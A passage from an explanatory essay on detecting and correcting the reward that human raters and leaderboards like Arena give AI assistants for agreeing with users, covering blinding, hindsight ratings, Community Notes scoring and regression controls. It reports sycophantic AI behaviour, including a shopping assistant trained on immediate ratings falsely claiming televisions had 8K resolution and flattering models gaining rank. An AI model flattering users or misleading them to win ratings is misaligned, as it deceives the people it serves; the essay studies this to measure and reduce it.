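Some of the difference in beliefs is warranted. A rational respondent who is right half the time, knows how the AI behaves and has no other clues can use the trial's probabilities to work out how likely an answer is to be correct. In the high-agreement groups, an answer that agrees with the respondent is 62.5% likely to be correct and one that disagrees is 55% likely. In the low-agreement groups, the figures are 75% and 47%. Agreement should therefore change beliefs by 7.5 percentage points in the high-agreement groups and 28 in the low-agreement groups. Respondents who react equally strongly in both aren't accounting for how often the AI repeats their mistakes.

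They would have to learn this from experience, which is easier in the trial than in ordinary use because respondents eventually see the correct answers. If respondents see them after every question, they will have had far more feedback than most users by the time they give their later ratings. Lu and Yin found that a single accuracy figure was enough to remove the detectable effect of agreement on reliance. The ratings respondents give before seeing each correct answer may therefore understate how much agreement affects ratings in ordinary use.

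Users who still prefer the AI that agreed with them after learning the correct answer may have reasons other than wanting agreement. They may forgive the AI for a mistake they also made, because they know how easy it was to make. On the political questions, some may reject the official answer and keep rating the AI by their own beliefs. A larger effect on the political questions than on the mathematics questions would be consistent with people rejecting the official answer, but it could also mean that people want agreement more on political subjects.

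### Opinions and estimates

Opinion questions have no correct answer to reveal, and reversing the conclusion can change the quality of the answer because one side may have better evidence. The comparison of supporters and opponents of a four-day week allows for this, provided researchers can find enough people on each side. Sun and Wang tested four topics on 101 people before choosing driverless cars, which 45% viewed positively and 40% negatively. For climate change, the figures were 70% and 10%, so answers that agreed with users would mostly have argued for the same conclusion.

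Sun and Wang's one-sided and balanced chatbots differ in completeness as well as agreement. A third version that argued only against the user would have been equally one-sided, and comparing it with the agreeing version would have come closer to isolating the effect of agreement.

It may be impossible to reverse a piece of personal advice without changing its quality. Someone who hates driving might be choosing between a job in the city centre and one in a distant suburb. Advice to take the suburban job goes against what they want, but it is also worse advice for them. Matching the two recommendations sentence by sentence for length and tone would not remove this difference in quality.

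Numerical questions let researchers vary the amount of agreement more finely. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, a group at MIT is running an experiment that separately varies "numerical" sycophancy, which moves an answer towards the user's belief, and "verbal" sycophancy, which means flattery and reassurance. Moving an answer usually changes its accuracy too, but researchers could avoid this by choosing two answers that are equally far from the truth. If a repair costs $100 and the user expects $80, an assistant could say $90 or $110. Both are wrong by $10, but $90 is closer to the user's estimate. This works as long as guessing too low is no worse than guessing too high.

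### Checking that only agreement changed

Before comparing ratings, researchers should ask people with no position on the subject to judge both versions for accuracy, clarity and strength of argument. They should decide in advance how large a difference in these judgments they can tolerate, then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because with 50 judges for each version and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a difference of almost half a point could go undetected. That is about as large as the effect of agreement on trust in the live chat about personal conflicts.

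Using a language model as the judge would be cheaper but risky, since the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested strongly preferred sycophantic versions. Such a judge might rate an answer as better argued because it agrees with the user.

Reading the conversations can reveal unintended changes. The instruction to support the user's leaning clearly worked, but when Conlon and Schwardmann analysed their transcripts, they found that it had also made the chatbot more flattering in all 30 tasks.

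Researchers also need to check that users noticed the intended difference. Sun and Wang asked participants whether the chatbot seemed to adjust its opinions to match theirs. The agreeing version scored 4.58 out of 7 and the balanced one 4.01, so the difference was noticeable but small. This question also measures whether participants suspected the chatbot of adapting to them, so someone who thought it sincerely shared their opinion could give it a low score. Asking participants what the chatbot concluded would show more directly whether they had noticed the agreement.

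Finally, people may rate an answer highly to show loyalty to their side, even if they don't believe it. Thaler tested for this by letting half the participants revise their original guesses after seeing the message. They were more likely to follow messages that suited their party, which suggests they trusted those messages more. If they had only wanted to express support for their party, they could have done so in their first guess and would have had no reason to change it afterward. In an experiment on AI assistants, researchers could measure users' confidence in their own answers for the same purpose. If agreement raises the assistant's rating but leaves that confidence unchanged, users probably aren't treating its agreement as evidence that they are right.

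## Changing who rates and what raters know

The experiments in the previous section require control over the assistant's answers. Evaluators without that control can instead change who rates the answers, or what the raters and the assistant know. Blinding means withholding information that could bias a rating or an answer, and evaluators can withhold several kinds.

| What evaluators hide | From whom | Bias this removes | Can raters still reward agreement? |
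|---|---|---|---|
| The model's name | The rater | The company's reputation | Yes |
| The user's opinion | The assistant | Tailoring the answer to the user | Yes, but the assistant can't produce agreement on purpose |
| The answer's conclusion | The rater | The rater's reaction to the conclusion | Only if they guess the conclusion |
| The user's identity | A third-party rater | Sympathy or prejudice towards the user | Yes, if the answer matches the rater's own opinion |

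### Hiding the model's name

Hiding the model's name, as leaderboards with anonymous votes do, stops people from rating a company's reputation instead of its answer, but it doesn't stop them from favoring answers they agree with. A supporter of a four-day week can tell that an answer saying it should become the standard agrees with them without knowing which model wrote it.

Hiding an assistant's name can give agreement more influence, because the name is sometimes useful evidence. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time and thinks an assistant is either 90% or 60% accurate. If the name makes them 95% sure that it is the better assistant, that confidence should rise to 96% after one agreement or fall to 93% after one disagreement, a gap of about 2.5 percentage points. Without the name, they might start at 50%, and the gap should then be 12.5 points.

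Gallup/Knight Foundation's *An Online Experimental Platform to Assess Trust in the Media* (2018) shows how much political disagreement about news remains when readers can't see who published it. Gallup invited 25,000 people to a website with recent articles from seven outlets, and 3,432 of them rated articles for trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The site randomly showed some people the outlet's name and hid it from others. Among people who saw articles without pictures, average trust was 3.22 with the name hidden and 3.08 with it shown. The gap between the parties' average ratings changed much more. The table gives Democrats' average rating minus Republicans' for these articles.

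| Outlet | Name hidden | Name shown |
|---|---|---|
| Media Matters | 0.80 | 2.13 |
| Vox | 1.36 | 2.08 |
| The New York Times | 1.00 | 2.14 |
| The Associated Press | 0.91 | 1.64 |
| Fox News | −0.05 | −1.85 |
| Breitbart News | −0.13 | −2.41 |
| 100PercentFedUp | −1.49 | −2.81 |

The average gap between the parties' ratings, regardless of which was higher, was 2.15 points with outlet names shown and 0.82 with them hidden. Hiding the names therefore removed about 60% of the gap, but a sizeable gap remained for some outlets. For example, Democrats rated unlabelled Vox articles 4.07 and Republicans rated them 2.71.

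Agreement with what the articles said is an obvious explanation for the remaining gap, but the two parties may also have rated different articles, since readers chose which ones to rate, and some readers may have recognised an outlet by its style. The figures by party also warrant some caution, because one of them (Democrats' average of 0.86 for 100PercentFedUp with the name shown) is below the bottom of the scale.

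Recruiting sceptical raters probably wouldn't help. According to Benton's *Biased News Media or Biased Readers?*, a summary of research on trust in news, the people who most distrust the news media tend to be the most biased readers.

### Hiding the user's opinion from the assistant

An assistant that doesn't know what the user thinks can't adjust its answer to match. Evaluators can have users record their position separately and then ask the assistant a neutral question, such as "Should a four-day week become the standard?" If the earlier source with 60% accuracy couldn't copy the user, it would agree with the user on 54% of questions instead of 66%, and users wouldn't mistake it for the source with 90% accuracy. Agreement would again be evidence of reliability, although users who simply enjoy it would still reward it.

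Hiding a user's opinion from the assistant completely is difficult. The assistant may remember earlier conversations or infer the user's politics from a passing remark. Accounts of personal matters usually include the user's opinion, since people who describe a quarrel tend to reveal whom they blame. Hiding the opinion also prevents some good answers. An assistant can't correct a user's belief that vaccines cause autism if it doesn't know the user holds it.

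Neutral questions also can't show how an assistant responds when users reveal their opinions, as they often do in ordinary use. Evaluators therefore need to ask each question both with and without a stated opinion. Any systematic difference between the answers shows how much the assistant tailors them to that opinion.

### Hiding the conclusion from the rater

If raters don't see an answer's conclusion, they can't reward the answer for agreeing with them. Academic journals have experimented with withholding a study's results from reviewers, partly because of evidence that the results affect how reviewers judge its methods.

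For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent a short manuscript to 75 reviewers for a behaviourist psychology journal and received 67 reviews. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity undermines their later interest in it, which behaviourists mostly denied. All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods. Some saw results that supported the behaviourist view. For others, Mahoney swapped the labels and data for two groups of children so that the same figures contradicted that view. A third set of reviewers saw no results, and the rest saw ambiguous ones. The table gives average scores on a scale of 0 to 6.

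| | Results supported the reviewer's view | No results | Results contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

The reviewers didn't know who had written the manuscript, but they still rated identical methods 1.8 points higher when the results agreed with their views. A general preference for clear findings can't explain this, because the findings in both versions were equally clear.

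The group that saw no results gives a neutral comparison, which most experiments on AI assistants lack. Its methods score was about halfway between those of the other two groups. Its scores for scientific contribution and the recommendation to publish were about as high as those of the group that saw welcome results, so unwelcome results lowered these ratings but welcome results didn't raise them. But each group had only 12 to 14 reviewers, and the difference in methods scores only just reached significance.

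A typing error in the manuscript accidentally tested how carefully reviewers read. The manuscript described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 25% of reviewers who liked the results noticed the error, compared with 71% of those who didn't. The error was equally visible in both versions, though reviewers who suspect a hidden flaw have some reason to look harder.

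Later research suggests that reviewers may react less strongly to results than this. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results?* describes a field experiment in which reviewers preferred statistically significant results, but not by a huge amount. It adds that the few earlier studies with similar designs generally found larger effects. These studies compare reactions to significant and inconclusive results, so they don't directly test whether reviewers prefer results that agree with their own views.

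Hiding names may also do little for peer review in general. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) combines trials of blinded review, which usually means hiding who wrote a manuscript. Blinding raised the quality of reviewers' reports by an estimated 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.36), a range that includes both a small harm and a modest benefit.

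Results-blind review instead hides a study's findings from reviewers. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) announced a pilot at the journal *BMC Psychology*. Reviewers first saw only a study's rationale and methods, and the journal accepted or rejected it in principle. The same reviewers then read the full manuscript. The journal could reverse an acceptance only if the results and discussion departed from the stated aims and methods without good reason.

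*Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review*, an early report on the pilot by Button, Clark and colleagues, found that authors had agreed to take part for 14 of the first 50 submissions. Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*, tried a similar process for a special issue of a political science journal, which received 19 submissions and published three. They found that reviewers paid close attention to theory and research design but struggled to decide what a study would be worth if it found no effect. Neither pilot had a comparison group, so they show that results-blind review is workable but not that it reduces bias.

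Evaluators could use the same two stages for an assistant's answer. Raters would judge the evidence and reasoning with the conclusion removed, then see the conclusion and explain any change to their rating. The size of the change would show how much the conclusion affected the rating. This could work for an estimated repair cost, because raters can check the list of parts and hours without seeing the total. It would work less well for a question about vaccines, where the evidence reveals the conclusion. Raters also can't judge whether a conclusion is correct until they see it, so first-stage ratings measure the quality of the reasoning but not the accuracy of the conclusion.

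Hiding the conclusion doesn't remove raters' preferences either. One of Mahoney's reviewers who saw no results wrote that the study would deserve publication only if the rewarded children did worse. Registered reports offer a partial remedy. Their reviewers approve the hypotheses and methods before data collection begins, as *Decisions, decisions* (2017) explains. Raters of AI answers could similarly decide what a good answer must include before they read any.

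### Third-party and expert raters

A third party has nothing to defend in the user's case. For example, the Reddit readers who judged the disputes in the experiments on personal conflicts were not involved in those disputes. Evaluators can make third parties more impartial by removing the user's name, sex, politics and other details that might attract sympathy or dislike, unless the advice depends on them.

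Third parties still have opinions of their own. Mahoney's reviewers were experts who gained nothing personally from the study's success, but they cared about the theory it tested. They also disagreed with one another far more than they expected. They predicted that the reliability of their methods ratings would be 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement, but it was 0.03. For their recommendations, they predicted 0.72, and the actual figure was 0.30.

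Averaging helps with some of this. The average recommendation of ten such reviewers would have a reliability of about 0.81, although methods ratings would need about 130 reviewers to reach 0.80. But averaging can't remove an opinion that the reviewers share. As Mahoney points out, referees could agree perfectly because they have the same ideological bias. Ten behaviourists would have produced a more stable preference for behaviourist results. A panel therefore needs members who disagree about the subject, and enough of them to average out individual quirks.

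It is less clear whether raters need to be experts. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on whether ordinary people can identify misinformation. In one study, small, politically balanced groups predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true. In another, even well-informed members of the public did worse than professionals. In a third, a large enough informed panel could outperform three expert journalists. Professionals may succeed partly because they leave the page and check what other sources report. Raters of AI answers could do the same if evaluators asked them to and gave them time.

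Third parties may also miss what the user needed. In the earlier example, a person who hates driving has to choose between a job in the city centre and one in a distant suburb. A rater who knows only the salaries might prefer advice to take the suburban job. Evaluators should tell raters that the user hates driving, but not which job the user already favours. Users can provide their requirements and opinions separately, although the requirements sometimes reveal the opinion.

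### Ratings made after the consequences are known

Evaluators can also ask the original user to rate a reply only after seeing how its advice turned out. Companies often train assistants on ratings that people give right after reading a reply, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that these ratings depend on what the rater expects to happen next, which the reply itself influences. An assistant can therefore earn a high rating by making the user too optimistic.

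Researchers tested an alternative, hindsight ratings, with shopping assistants. During training, a larger language model played the customer. It asked about products, chose whether to buy one, and learned whether the product met its requirement before rating the assistant. In one example, an assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained on hindsight ratings said that none of them did.

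Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of two assistants, trained in these two ways. Each person had a requirement, asked about product features that they couldn't see, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and could return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
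|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable product. By this measure, one assistant left its users worse off than if they had bought nothing and the other helped them, but users' immediate ratings of the two were nearly identical. Among users of the assistant trained on immediate ratings, initial satisfaction had no detectable correlation with utility.

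This is strong evidence against relying on immediate ratings, but it is only indirectly about agreement, because telling customers that a product has what they want pleases them without agreeing with any belief they have stated. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the version trained on hindsight ratings 0.667. These differences are in the expected direction but small.

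Shopping also suits the method unusually well, because buyers soon discover whether a television has 8K resolution. With most advice, people see only the result of what they did. Someone who ends a friendship because an assistant took their side won't learn how an apology would have gone. If the friend stops replying, the user may take this as proof that the assistant was right. Good advice can also turn out badly by chance, so evaluators need enough outcomes for luck to average out.

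Simulating outcomes avoids the wait for real ones. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation gives the assistant no incentive to mislead, because the assistant's reply can't change what the simulation predicts about a given choice. But if the simulation reproduces a misconception that many users hold, rating in hindsight will still reward answers that repeat it, even though it removes the benefit of making false promises.

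### Combining raters who disagree

Another approach is to accept that raters favour their own side, and to look for answers that both sides rate highly. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, does this for notes that users write to correct or explain posts. Twitter, as the network was then called, launched it as Birdwatch. Other users rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful, and Wojcik and colleagues recognised that many people might rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits their beliefs. They predict each rating as

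rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The general mean, μ, reflects how readily people call notes helpful. The rater term, i_u, accounts for how lenient the rater is. The viewpoint numbers, f_u and f_n, place the rater and the note on a scale that the algorithm learns from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side of the scale and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note term, i_n, is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other terms, and it serves as the note's score.

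The algorithm chooses the values that best predict the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy for the mean, rater terms and note terms as for the viewpoints, so the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can. A note gets a high score only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. In the version Wojcik and colleagues describe, the system classified a note as helpful if it scored at least 0.40.

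An invented example with four raters shows why this differs from counting votes. Ann, Ben and Cat have a viewpoint of +1, and Dan has a viewpoint of −1. All four are equally lenient, the general mean is 0.5, and the calculation omits the penalties.

| | Note P | Note Q | Note R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (+1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben (+1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat (+1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dan (−1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of helpful votes | 75% | 75% | 100% |
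| Note's viewpoint | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0 |
| Note term | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Notes P and Q have the same number of helpful votes. But viewpoint explains all of P's ratings, since 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 gives 1 for Ann, Ben and Cat, and 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 gives 0 for Dan. Q scores higher because raters on both sides support it, but only R passes the threshold.

With the viewpoints fixed, the note term is the average of the two sides' average ratings, minus the general mean. Dan therefore has as much influence as the other three combined. If he changed his vote on Q, Q's score would fall from 0.33 to −0.17. Weighting the sides equally prevents the larger side from outvoting the smaller one, but it makes the score unreliable when one side has few raters. In practice, a note needs at least five ratings.

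Wojcik and colleagues tested the method in surveys of Twitter users. In one, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen only because they had received at least 84% helpful votes. Democrats found the algorithm's choices about three percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about ten. In a later survey, notes chosen by the final version reduced agreement with misleading posts by 26%. The results show that the chosen notes were persuasive and had broad appeal, but the surveys didn't directly measure whether the notes were accurate.

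### Showing both parties the same political answers

In the experiment described earlier on the political slant of language models' answers, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the models neutral questions and showed the same answers to people in both parties. This prevented the models from tailoring their answers to the raters.

According to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the answers of all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw one in the answers of seven companies' models. Raters saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's answers as in Google's. These results describe models from early 2025, but they show that Republicans and Democrats can agree about which companies' answers lean further, even when they disagree about how far they lean.

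Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture*, which covers a later round of the research, also reports ratings of answer quality. Republicans rated answers with a Republican slant higher than Democrats did, and the reverse was true for answers with a Democratic slant. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers without a slant highest for quality. Hall concludes that Americans don't want sycophantic political answers.

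That conclusion depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. If they used raters' own judgments to decide which answers were unslanted, some of those answers may simply have agreed with the rater, like the validating chatbot that seemed unbiased to people in the study by Rathje and colleagues. In another test, researchers avoided this problem by instructing models to take a neutral stance. Harrison reports that people found the resulting answers less biased and of higher quality, and trusted them more. However, the instruction also made the answers more careful in tone, which may have contributed to these ratings.

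### When the assistant tailors its answers

Community Notes shows everyone the same text, but an assistant can give each user a different answer. If evaluators combine ratings from users' own conversations, people on both sides of an issue may rate the assistant highly because it agreed with them.

Suppose a candid assistant gives everyone the same fair-minded argument for a four-day week, and 90% of supporters and 50% of opponents find it helpful. The average of the two sides is 70%, so with a general mean of 0.5 the assistant's score is 0.20. A flattering assistant argues for the four-day week to supporters and against it to opponents. If 90% of both groups find this helpful, its score is 0.40 and its estimated viewpoint is exactly neutral. Only the flattering assistant would pass the Community Notes threshold, even though the method is designed to remove the effect of agreement.

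The solution is to use a fixed set of answers and show each one to both sides. The flattering assistant's argument for the four-day week might then appeal to 90% of supporters and 30% of opponents, and its argument against it to 30% of supporters and 90% of opponents. Each answer would score 0.10, below the candid assistant's 0.20.

Evaluators should collect some of these answers from users who have revealed their opinions, because an assistant has little to flatter in a neutral question. They can ask the same question once as a supporter and once as an opponent, then remove the user's opinion from what the raters see. This works for public questions but is harder for advice about a private quarrel, where the natural opposing raters are the two people involved and one of them usually isn't available.

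Even with fixed answers, both sides may accept something false. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that Community Notes can't guarantee accuracy, and that it may fail to select good notes on subjects where the two sides agree on very little. In the opening example about vaccines, suppose the reply that rejects any link with autism seems helpful to 95% of people who accept the evidence and 20% of those who don't, while the evasive reply seems helpful to 70% and 75%. If evaluators treat these groups as the two sides, the accurate reply scores 0.08 and the evasive one 0.23.

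Hall's essay similarly distinguishes questions of value, where neutrality is a virtue, from questions with overwhelming evidence, where an assistant should state the answer. Harrison reports that Hall and colleagues plan to collect slant ratings on subjects where the facts are clear, and that Hall thinks people may see bias even in an assistant that promises only to tell facts. Including such questions would let evaluators check cross-party scores against an answer key. If false or evasive answers regularly score higher than correct ones, evaluators shouldn't use the scores to judge trustworthiness on matters of fact.

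## What agreement means for arena leaderboards

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), the best-known public ranking of AI assistants, takes few of these precautions. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. The voter wrote the prompt, so if it contains a mistaken belief, someone who holds that belief decides which reply wins.

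### From votes to scores

Arena computes its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from paired contests. Each AI model has a rating R, and the probability that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two models with equal ratings each win half their battles against each other. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64%, and one with a 200-point lead wins 76%. The software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, so a model that wins half its battles against strong opponents ranks above one that wins half against weak opponents. Arena counts only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names, according to its *FAQ*.

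A vote for a correct reply and a vote for a flattering one have the same effect on these ratings. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the research group that started the site tried to separate at least one influence on votes, the style of the reply. It wrote the Bradley-Terry model as a regression and added terms for style:

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each β is a model's rating, in units of about 174 points. Each z is a difference in style between the two replies, and its γ is how much voters reward that difference. LMSYS measured style by length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For length, z is based on (length A − length B)/(length A + length B), so twenty extra words matter a lot between replies of 20 and 40 words, but hardly at all between replies of 500 and 520.

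Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, while the others were 0.031 or less. If LMSYS scaled each difference to have a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, a reply one standard deviation longer gains about 43 points, enough to win 56% of battles between otherwise equal models. When LMSYS controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

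LMSYS warns that this analysis is observational. A long reply may also be better, for example because it shows its reasoning, and controlling for length then removes some credit the model earned.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji counts and tone to the regression. A language model sorted replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones slightly more often than not, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Chen and colleagues call their analysis observational, so positive replies may have won partly because they were better in other ways.

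Controlling for sentiment doesn't control for agreement. The classifier was instructed to ignore the user's messages, so it couldn't detect whether a reply agreed with the user. It would probably label a cheerful correction as positive and a curt "Yes, correct" as neutral.

### What Arena corrects for today

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which covers July 2025 to late October 2026, lists no correction for sentiment or agreement. Style control is still part of the system, and the ranking code released with LMArena's *Arena-Rank* in December 2025 includes it. In August 2025, Arena made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there. This implies style control was the default on at least some other leaderboards.

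Arena does correct for biases when it finds them. In May 2026, it began counting votes from battles that interrupt ordinary chats. These votes favoured the reply on the left, and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. Agreement is harder to correct for than these biases, because a reply's position on the screen has no bearing on whether it deserves to win, while a reply that agrees with the user may deserve to win because the user may be right.

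### Do voters favour agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, the dataset of crowdworkers' choices discussed earlier, on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices when the others stayed the same.

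Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, though no feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthful replies also had an advantage, so the crowdworkers seem to have rewarded both agreement and truth, at least as far as GPT-4 could recognise truth. However, their judgments weren't Arena votes, and they were only imagining that they had written the prompts.

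Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, measured agreement in Arena votes directly by grading 12,759 comparisons in which the user had made a claim. The table compares the results with their HH-RLHF results, mentioned earlier, and those for Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries. The last column leaves out comparisons in which both replies were equally agreeable.

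| Dataset | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable reply, where they differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Arena voters and HH-RLHF crowdworkers therefore favoured agreement about equally overall, but they differed much more on particular kinds of claim. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

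| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

We would expect people who want correct answers to prefer agreement with valid factual claims. The 23.4-point gap for invalid moral and interpersonal claims is more worrying, because users tended to prefer the more supportive reply even when the grader judged that they were wrong, perhaps about a quarrel or how to treat somebody. The gap also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims on Arena to 16.3 for high-stakes ones.

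The 23.4 figure may be imprecise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report only groups of more than 100 comparisons, and in a group just above that size the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. Even so, the gap would be clearly above zero.

The datasets may differ partly because the people choosing between replies had different roles. An Arena voter who has described a quarrel has a stake in it. HH-RLHF crowdworkers were told to choose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request, but they had less to defend because they were only pretending to be users. Community Alignment was built to study diverse values, and its annotators may have thought more about what a good reply should say than about which one they liked.

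But the datasets also differ in their prompts and replies, so we can't attribute the contrast to instructions alone. Arena could test this by giving a sample of its battles to outside raters. Some would choose the reply they liked better, and others the one that gave the user better advice. If the second group showed no preference for agreement on the same replies, Arena could easily change the wording of its voting question.

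### How many points agreement could be worth

In a battle where the user has made a claim and the two replies differ in agreeableness, the more agreeable reply has a 59% chance of winning. This corresponds to a lead of about 63 rating points.

Most battles aren't like this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 Arena comparisons. If they sampled the full 50,000, about a quarter contained a claim. A model that was always more agreeable than its opponent in battles with a claim, but otherwise equally good, would win 52.3% of all its battles, a lead of about 16 points.

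No real model could reach this figure without changing how it replies, because in about half of the comparisons with a claim, the two replies were equally agreeable. The next table gives estimates for less extreme cases.

| How agreeable the model is | Advantage in overall rating |
|---|---|
| More agreeable in every battle that contains a claim | 16 points |
| More agreeable whenever replies differ, with as many ties as today | 8 points |
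| More agreeable in 60% of the battles where replies differ | 1.5 points |

For comparison, LMArena published a sample ranking in December 2025 in which the tenth-placed model was 18 points behind the fourth. An extra 16 points would have moved the tenth-placed model up to sixth, and an extra 8 would have moved it to ninth, but an extra 1.5 would not have changed its rank. Agreement probably explains little of the difference between good and bad models, but it could affect the order of models with nearly equal ratings.

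All three estimates assume that agreement caused the wins. The more agreeable replies may have won because they were longer, came from better models or were correct, in which case the estimates are too high. But if the grader sometimes misjudged which reply was more agreeable, those mistakes would have pushed the 59% towards 50% and made the estimates too low. Even if agreement caused the whole effect, some of it is warranted, since voters who are usually right should take agreement as a sign that a reply is correct.

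The estimates also average over all kinds of claims. If half of the comparisons involving invalid moral claims were ties, as in the Arena data as a whole, a 23.4-point gap would mean that the more agreeable reply won 74% of the rest, an advantage of about 184 rating points. Agreement could therefore strongly affect a leaderboard for relationship advice and hardly affect one for programming.

### Building an agreement control

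To add agreement to the regression, a grader identifies what the user claimed in the prompt, then rates each reply on a scale like the seven-level one Bhattacharjee and colleagues use, which runs from strong challenge to explicit validation. In the regression, z is 1 if A's reply agrees more with the user, −1 if B's does, and 0 if they agree equally or the user claimed nothing. The software estimates γ, the value of agreement, together with the models' ratings.

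The grader should be accurate, and evaluators shouldn't tell it which model wrote which reply or which one won. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader, a language model, matched the majority of human labellers on 275 of 299 test items. Evaluators should also repeat the grading with models from different companies, because Arena (2026) reports that language models acting as judges choose their own replies 70% more often than people choose those replies. The grader will still miss some opinions because the user never states them.

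The control can fail even when the grading is perfect. Suppose two models answer 90% and 60% of questions correctly, their errors are unrelated, and every voter is right about the answers. The voters don't care about agreement. They choose a correct reply over an incorrect one 75% of the time, and pick at random when both replies are correct or both are incorrect. The better model wins 57.5% of battles, and its 53-point lead is deserved.

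In these battles, the correct reply is always the one that agrees with the user, so the regression gives agreement a value of 191 points and rates both models the same. The control removes the better model's entire lead, even though nobody voted for a reply because it agreed with them. If 30% of the users were wrong, the control would still reduce the lead from 53 points to about 46.

The same control gives a more sensible result when a candid model competes with a flatterer. Suppose users are wrong on 30% of questions. The models give equally good answers when users are right, but the flatterer also endorses users' mistakes and wins 59% of the battles where they are wrong. The flatterer leads by 19 rating points without the control, which removes that entire unearned lead. The candid model still gets no credit for correcting people, because the control can't add the votes that mistaken users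 should have cast for the correct answer.

To avoid punishing models that are right when users are right, the term has to depend on whether the claim is valid. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 75% of battles when the user is right and 55% when the user is wrong. These are worth 191 and 35 points. On a question with two options, the agreeing reply is also the correct one when the user is right and the incorrect one when the user is wrong. If agreement itself is worth a and correctness is worth c, then

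a + c = 191 and a − c = 35,

so a is 113 points and c is 78. Arena could then fix the value of agreement at 113 points, subtract it from each battle and fit the models' ratings again, leaving the credit for correctness in place.

This works only if correctness is worth as much to voters who are wrong as to those who are right, which is unlikely because voters who are wrong don't know which reply is correct. If they can't tell at all, c is zero for them, so a is 35 points and correctness is worth 156 points to the voters who are right. The same votes are therefore consistent with any value of agreement from 35 to 113 points. A cautious evaluator would subtract 35, or publish the rankings for both values and see which models change places.

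For claims based on values, agreement can't be correct or incorrect, so there is less reason to let it affect the ratings. But one side may still have better evidence, so before removing that effect, evaluators would need to compare supporters and opponents, as in the earlier example of the four-day week.

### Separate scores and fixed prompts

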